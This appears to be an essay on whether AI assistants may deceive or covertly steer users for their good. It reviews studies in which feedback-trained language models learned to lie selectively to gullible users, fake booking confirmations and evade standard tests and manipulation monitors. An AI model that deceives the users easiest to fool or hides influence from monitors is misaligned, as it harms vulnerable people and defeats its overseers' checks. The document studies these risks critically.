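If half of the people who prefer the café would accept an open offer, the assistant has to be more than 67% sure that a person prefers it before lying has a better expected outcome than making the offer. That threshold rises to 83% if 80% would accept. An assistant with a wrong user model can easily be that confident. The one that mistook an inattentive programmer for an unwilling one was 99.9% sure after five rejections.

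An outsider can check some of these judgements. If the rover's assistant says the sensor is accurate, an engineer can test it on rocks of known quality, so the person doesn't have to take the assistant's word for it. No such test can show whether the passenger should value a vegan meal above a doughnut. Calling a choice irrational can also be a way of dismissing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry mentions the writer Sarah Skwire's suggestion that two economists call some sales practices manipulative mainly because consumers make choices the economists consider irrational.

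### Whether an open method would work

An assistant that looks for the quickest way to win agreement will often find that a lie is slightly quicker than the truth. In the earthquake rescue, for example, the false explanation was shorter than the honest one. If such small savings count in judging what "works as well", the fourth premise is nearly always true and justifies lying to save a few seconds. The premise matters morally only if it means that no open method works nearly as well.

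Open methods often come close, because an explanation can correct the limit that made help necessary. Six steps before the shop, the passenger values the direct route at 1 because they expect to reach the café. If the car convinces them that they will stop for a doughnut, they will value the direct route at only 0.57 and the detour at 0.83, so they will choose the detour themselves, as Beth does. But a passenger who replies "not this time" will still think the detour wastes two steps. The car could show them what happened on their last five trips, which would be more convincing than a general warning about willpower.

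The philosopher Neil Levy defends "nudges to reason", a kind of influence between argument and trickery that makes people respond better to the evidence, for example by presenting it through a source they trust. Reminding someone of something they have forgotten works in a similar way, as does splitting a large code change into pieces they can check. None of these methods requires secrecy. They also weaken the case for deception, because they offer an honest alternative when a dry explanation fails.

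Levy's defence is limited because a trusted source makes people more likely to believe false claims as well as true ones. This kind of influence therefore improves someone's reasoning only if the claim is well supported. An assistant that found a more persuasive source for its own mistake would make the person's reasoning worse.

### Whether a good result is enough

According to the fifth premise, people's control over their own decisions is valuable only for its results. Most philosophers who write about manipulation reject this view. As Noggle points out, if manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it did, nobody could object at all to manipulation that helped its target, and most people find that implausible.

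Noggle tests the alternative with the case of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. This seems to protect her autonomy, meaning her ability to run her life by her own judgement, and few people would say the friend acted wrongly overall. But it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. One explanation is that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy to protect it in the long run. On this view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

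Renzo offers a different explanation. Someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still imposes an end on you, which is that you achieve the goal. They therefore don't treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The passenger's freedom includes being able to give up on the café.

Other philosophers doubt that autonomy explains much about why manipulation is wrong. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that a self-governing person would not reject all of it, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Even if they are correct, the false road closure is hard to defend. It works only on passengers who would otherwise have used their right to override, so it violates a right the design gave them.

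Courts have sometimes protected a similar right to information regardless of its effect on the outcome. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) cites a 2004 British case, *Chester v Afshar*, in which a surgeon had not warned a patient of a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The court held the surgeon liable without requiring the patient to prove that she would never have had the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also note that support for withholding the truth in medicine has fallen among both doctors and patients.

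Thaler and Sunstein, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, propose testing a government policy by asking whether the people responsible would be willing to defend it in public. The test also suits assistants. A company could announce, "If you ask for help with your diet, this car will avoid doughnut shops." The policy would still work, and passengers who disliked it could decline. If the company announced, "This car will sometimes invent road closures," passengers would stop believing in the closures and the policy would fail. The filtered list of software versions also passes the test, because a programmer who knows about the filter gets more from the list than one who doesn't.

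The test catches influence that depends on secrecy, but it would miss an assistant that nagged people if the company selling it was open about the nagging. A particular passenger also may not have read a public statement, let alone agreed to it. A car that took the detour would therefore do better to tell the passenger at the time and make it easy to refuse, because the right to override is most useful to someone who knows there is something to override.

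### Whether trust survives discovery

A lie that works once may not keep working over a long relationship. If a passenger has a 5% chance of discovering the lie on each trip, more than half of passengers will have discovered it after 14 trips. They may then ignore warnings about real road closures and refuse detours they would once have allowed. Because many people use the same assistant, one passenger's discovery can also make others suspicious.

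Doctors face a version of this problem with placebos. A placebo works partly because patients trust the person who prescribes it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's warning about "cumulative harm": each deception that becomes known weakens the trust that later ones depend on. They also describe proposed conditions for using placebos: the illness must respond well to them, the alternatives must be ineffective or risky, and the patient must strongly need some prescription. A car that deceived its passengers about a detour would fail the second condition if it could have explained the detour instead.

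According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), psychologists may deceive participants in experiments if the benefits justify it, but must eventually tell them. This is a partial remedy, and the paper also reports a concern that people who have learned to expect tricks will behave differently in honest experiments. An assistant that admitted the deception at the end of every journey would respect the passenger more than one that never did, but the passenger would probably believe the road closure story only once.

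Some people might forgive the lie, or even be grateful for it, as Tonya might be. Their reaction would depend partly on whether the assistant had been right. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests that people may be much more critical of a machine whose deliberate lie turned out badly than of one that made an honest mistake.

### What people say they accept

For *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati recruited 147 people online, paid them a dollar each, and asked them about misleading a teammate for the good of the team during an imagined earthquake rescue. For 49 of them, both teammates were human. Another 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and the remaining 48 imagined misleading a robot themselves.

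Participants rated three kinds of behaviour on a five-point scale:

- falsely reporting that an area is already searched and clear, so that the teammate will go elsewhere;
- explaining a roundabout route by falsely saying that one door is blocked, when the real reason is rubble in several other places;
- blocking the teammate's path, so that they have to take a longer route and unlock a door that the other one needs.

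They then rated each behaviour again on the assumption that the teammate would probably find out from a replay.

People were divided about evenly between approving and disapproving of the false report, regardless of who was misleading whom, and the prospect of discovery made little difference. They were more favourable towards the false explanation, but their support disappeared if the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. They were ambivalent about one human blocking another's path and more accepting when a robot did the blocking. About 60% approved when the robot was blocked.

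Across all the questions, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so. They were about 10 percentage points more positive about misleading a robot. The most popular behaviour was a human explaining a route to another human with a simplification that was accurate but had not been used to plan the route. Only 15% objected to this.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public seems positive towards lying for the greater good when the teammate won't find out. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because opinion was divided and only the group of 50 judged a machine that misled a person. At that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Participants were also judging an imaginary emergency in which lives were at stake and radio time was short, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would judge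 a car that lies about a doughnut shop. Support also vanished when the deceived person would find out, which suggests that people doubted whether they could justify the lie to that person.

What a machine hides seems to matter too. QUT describes a survey of 498 people, led by Andres Rosero, that compared robots that lied about the outside world, hid an ability, or faked one. People objected most to a cleaning robot that concealed that it was filming. They were most tolerant of a care robot that lied to a patient with dementia to spare the patient distress. Only the care robot deceived someone for that person's own sake.

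Designers can use surveys like these to choose an assistant's default behaviour, but majority approval doesn't mean that the person in the car has consented. If half of passengers would welcome a protective lie and half would resent it, an assistant has to find out how its own passenger feels, and the simplest way is to ask before the journey starts.

People may also fail to notice that an assistant is steering them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with a chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim that served its owner, and others had one that was meant to do good. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation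 or persuasion, the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. A designer who screened an assistant's messages for manipulative tactics could therefore miss large changes in what people believed. Shen and colleagues add that even a well-meant hidden aim can be paternalistic if it moves someone away from a choice they have thought through.

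## Keeping an assistant from exploiting the limits it has found

De Peuter and Kaski warn in their ethical statement that an assistant with a highly accurate user model could find ways to weaken a person's control, for example by exploiting the person's biases. They think having the assistant give advice offers some protection, because it has to be understandable to convince anyone. But an assistant that has to convince people also benefits from being persuasive when it is wrong.

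The danger is greatest when the assistant's reward depends on the person's approval. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on programmers' ratings. When two tests fail, an honest report gets approval 50% of the time. Programmers who never check approve a false report that all the tests pass 90% of the time, and those who check approve it 10% of the time. If 2% of programmers never check, lying to everyone gets approval only 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% of the time, so training discourages it. But an assistant that can tell who never checks can lie to them and be honest with the rest, which gets approval 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 50.8% of the time. Training then rewards this selective lying, and the company sees only a 0.8-point improvement in its ratings.

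A penalty for being overridden, like the one in Çelikok and colleagues' experiments, creates a similar incentive to stop the person from objecting.

### What language models learned from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval would produce this behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. Over several rounds, they trained it to give more of the responses that users liked and fewer of the ones that users disliked. Other language models simulated the users.

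| Conversation | Why users approve of bad answers | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | They want support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | They can't see that the booking has failed | Say that it succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | They enjoy it in the short term | Leave out the drawbacks |
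| Politics | They like agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In the booking task, no user could see the error message, so they all had the same limit. In the therapy task, the researchers also varied the share of susceptible users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

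Nobody had asked for the false booking confirmations. A company that programs a car to avoid doughnut shops knows what it has done and can defend or withdraw the policy. But Williams and colleagues' training procedure reinforced whatever earned approval, and a developer would have had to read the right conversations to learn which behavior that was. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines deception by its effects, without requiring intent. An AI system deceives someone if its signals lead them to a false belief and they respond in a way that benefits the system. The false booking confirmations fit this definition.

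Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users had the same scores for flattery and toxic language as before training. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples** had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.
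- **Filtering the training data** with a second language model, which removed conversations it judged harmful, often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to a susceptible user, and it nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model really chooses its replies. But it shows that training can produce both manipulation and a justification for it based on the user's well-being, so an assistant's claim that it misled someone for their own good is weak evidence that the deception was for their good.

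The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They also call the advice task unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users would need to respond this way, and they found the same pattern in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

Paid evaluators are harder to target than users, because the assistant usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A company could therefore reduce the risk by not training an assistant on the approval of the people it models. The assistant could still learn tricks that work on evaluators in general.

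### Measurements with real people

Williams and colleagues cite an experiment with human evaluators from the same year, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a language model to convince people that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

Shen and colleagues gave chatbots hidden aims by writing them into the instructions, so the results don't show whether a model would learn such aims. Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, but some rose and others fell, and the median change was close to zero. These figures include conversations in which the chatbot had no hidden aim, so they don't show how much the hidden aims contributed.

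The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict how the person's rating would change. The models' predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The best of the older scores for manipulation or persuasion, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated with the size of the change at only 0.14. GPT-4o's predictions were best when the chatbot had a profile of the person and a harmful aim (0.54). All four models did worst when the chatbot had a profile and a well-meant aim (0.18 to 0.34). A company that used such predictions to monitor its assistant would therefore have the most trouble with hidden influence that was meant to help.

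Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and co-workers, in which people who talked to an AI with a hidden manipulative objective shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only the objective was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological tactics, which suggests that banning particular tactics would not prevent much of the harm.

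It is less clear how much knowing a person helps an AI persuade them. According to Shen and colleagues, one study found that chatbots with a little demographic data were much more persuasive than human opponents in debates. Another found that tailoring political messages to their readers had mixed benefits, since the generic messages were already persuasive. These studies used facts such as age and political views, so they don't show what an assistant could do with an estimate of someone's memory or foresight.

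### Removing the reward for changing beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training an assistant so that it gains nothing by influencing certain parts of the world. They call these parts "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to harm them by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Applied to beliefs, the method works as follows:

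1. The designer chooses a default, such as the assistant doing nothing, and predicts what the person would then believe.
2. For each possible action, the training procedure calculates the reward as if the person still held those beliefs.
3. The assistant learns to choose the action with the highest reward in that calculation.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river. Taking the long path earns 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary robot pushes them. If the person's position counts as delicate, the calculation assumes that they are still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing and the robot takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the robot will take the short path.

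We can apply the method to the passenger who prefers the café but will give in at the doughnut shop. Suppose the override cost is 0.1, so the passenger would refuse the two-step detour but allow a one-step detour. Suppose also that they believe whatever the car tells them, and that the meal is worth 10 and the doughnut 4.

| What the car does | Ordinary objective | Beliefs treated as delicate |
|---|---|---|
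| Takes the direct route | 4 | 4 |
| Says the road is closed and takes the two-step detour | 10 | 3.9 |
| Explains the temptation and takes the two-step detour | 10 | 3.9 |
| Takes a one-step detour, if there is one | 10 | 10 |

In the second and third rows, the new calculation assumes that the passenger has learned nothing from the car, so the passenger overrides the detour and ends up with a doughnut. This removes the car's reason to lie, but also its reason to explain the temptation. The problem is worse for an assistant that only gives advice, because everything it achieves depends on changing what the person thinks. A designer could make an exception for honest explanations, but would then have to define which explanations are honest, and the method was meant to avoid specifying what counts as good influence.

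Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method in a simulated article recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the method slowed changes in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences changed somewhat even with random recommendations, and they changed faster when users kept seeing the same topic, which accurate recommendations tend to cause. A coding assistant that always suggested familiar patterns could narrow a programmer's tastes in the same way, even if it had no incentive to do so.

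The calculation also requires predicting what the person would have believed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't establish this over more than one step. The designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions, so the safeguard also depends on a user model.

### Charging the assistant for influence

A penalty allows the assistant to influence people but reduces its reward for doing so. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to recommendations. They chose two reference points they considered fairly safe, rather than defining good and bad changes. These were the user's starting preferences and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained a system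 to choose items that would score well by both of these and by the user's current preferences.

| How well the chosen items suited | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system drove users towards one kind of content, which they then enjoyed but would not have liked at the start. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the score by current preferences by 30%. The researchers had designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing users' preferences, so it doesn't show how often real systems have this incentive.

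These figures also come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences would change. A company would have to learn this from users' past behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues tried that, their learned model gave an unpenalised system a total score of 7.17, but the system's true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, but it failed to capture much of the harm.

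The penalty also applies to changes that improve people's beliefs. Someone who learns from an assistant that the rover's sensor is accurate might never have formed that belief without the assistant. Penalizing the assistant for moving people away from what they would have believed on their own would discourage it from correcting them.

The choice between the summary and the manual shows how hard it is to set the size of a penalty. Emmons and colleagues didn't propose one, so the following figures are an illustration. For a person with k = 1, hiding the exact values raised expected utility by 0.066. With a penalty below 0.066 for hiding them, the assistant would still show this person the summary, and with a higher penalty it would show the manual. The gain is below 0.09 for every value of k, so a penalty of 0.1 would make the assistant show everyone the manual.

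That penalty wouldn't stop the car from lying about the road, because the lie gains 6. A penalty above 6 would stop the lie, but it would also stop the assistant from removing unusable software versions from a list, which gains only 0.6 if a working installation is worth 1. A single penalty therefore can't prevent the lie and still allow the harmless filtering. The designer has to set different penalties for different kinds of influence, which again means deciding which kinds are acceptable.

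Someone also has to set the penalty the assistant receives for influencing what a person believes. A company that profits from users' approval has a reason to set it too low. The person knows best how much they mind being influenced, and might accept any summary but no lies. But they can't judge influence they don't notice. A regulator could require a minimum penalty, but would have trouble checking how it was applied across millions of private conversations. If the assistant instead learned the penalty from the person's reactions, it could reduce the penalty by making them mind less.

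### When the person's preferences can change

An assistant that aims to satisfy someone's preferences may be able to do so by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in general. In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time and adds up the scores gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him.

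Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement of the assistant's actions counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The assistant converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The assistant converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person at the start | It resists later changes of mind, or pushes someone into a life they come to hate |
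| The person as they would have become without the assistant | It doesn't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, provided the assistant doesn't affect how their preferences develop | Often it can only do nothing |
| The person now, with no thought for the future | It offers clickbait, and is less capable |
| The version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the assistant may still push the person away from that version |
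| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than with no assistant | It may only be able to do nothing |

The third row includes Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become one and keep him in that life even after he came to dislike it.

Most assistants that correct for people's limits use the seventh objective. Carroll and colleagues place Evans and colleagues' early work on biases in this group. The Food Truck experiment belongs there too, because it scored each trip without the discounting that tempts the passenger outside the doughnut shop. The eighth objective does not favour one version of the passenger over another, but it would rule out the detour even if the passenger had asked for help with temptation before setting off. This is because the passenger outside the shop values the doughnut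 at 4 and the café at 2.5, and by those values the detour makes them worse off.

These examples don't prove that every possible objective fails. But better inference wouldn't solve the problem, because the analysis already assumes that the assistant knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change. The mathematics alone can't solve it either, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the same influence seem welcome.

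Their model doesn't let people directly express preferences about how they want to be influenced, as a passenger does by asking for help with temptation. Filling that gap may help. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The problem is also less severe for beliefs about facts, which an outsider can check.

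### Company rules and the law

Companies and legislators have dealt with the problem by restricting particular kinds of influence. The assistant that puts the safest patch at the top of a programmer's list is a useful test case because its nudge is hidden but helps the programmer.

Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to be helpful without acting deceptively, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "non-deceptive" and "non-manipulative" among the constitution's standards of honesty. It also quotes Anthropic's reason for them, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The hidden ordering would probably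 fail that test if it worked only because the programmer didn't know about it, but labelling the list "safest first" would remove the objection.

OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. The version described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* required models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than their own view of what is good for society, because it values human autonomy. If the programmer had asked for safe changes, putting the safest patch first would follow their instructions. Hiding the reason for that order would still steer them without their knowledge, which fits badly with helping them make their own decision.

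European law sets a much higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The patch ordering would almost certainly be legal because it causes no significant harm. A lie about a closed road that got a passenger to the café would almost certainly be legal too, although it would break both companies' rules. A therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs could fall under the ban. The ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective, so it could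 apply to influence that arose by accident in training. But a company might argue that a technique nobody chose was not "purposefully" manipulative.

A company's rules describe the behaviour it wants, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always follow its rules. Williams and colleagues' model began with safety training, but a few rounds of training on approval overrode it. To find out whether its assistant follows the rules, a company would have to examine how the assistant treats the people who are easiest to influence. If they make up 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations will include two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of including none.
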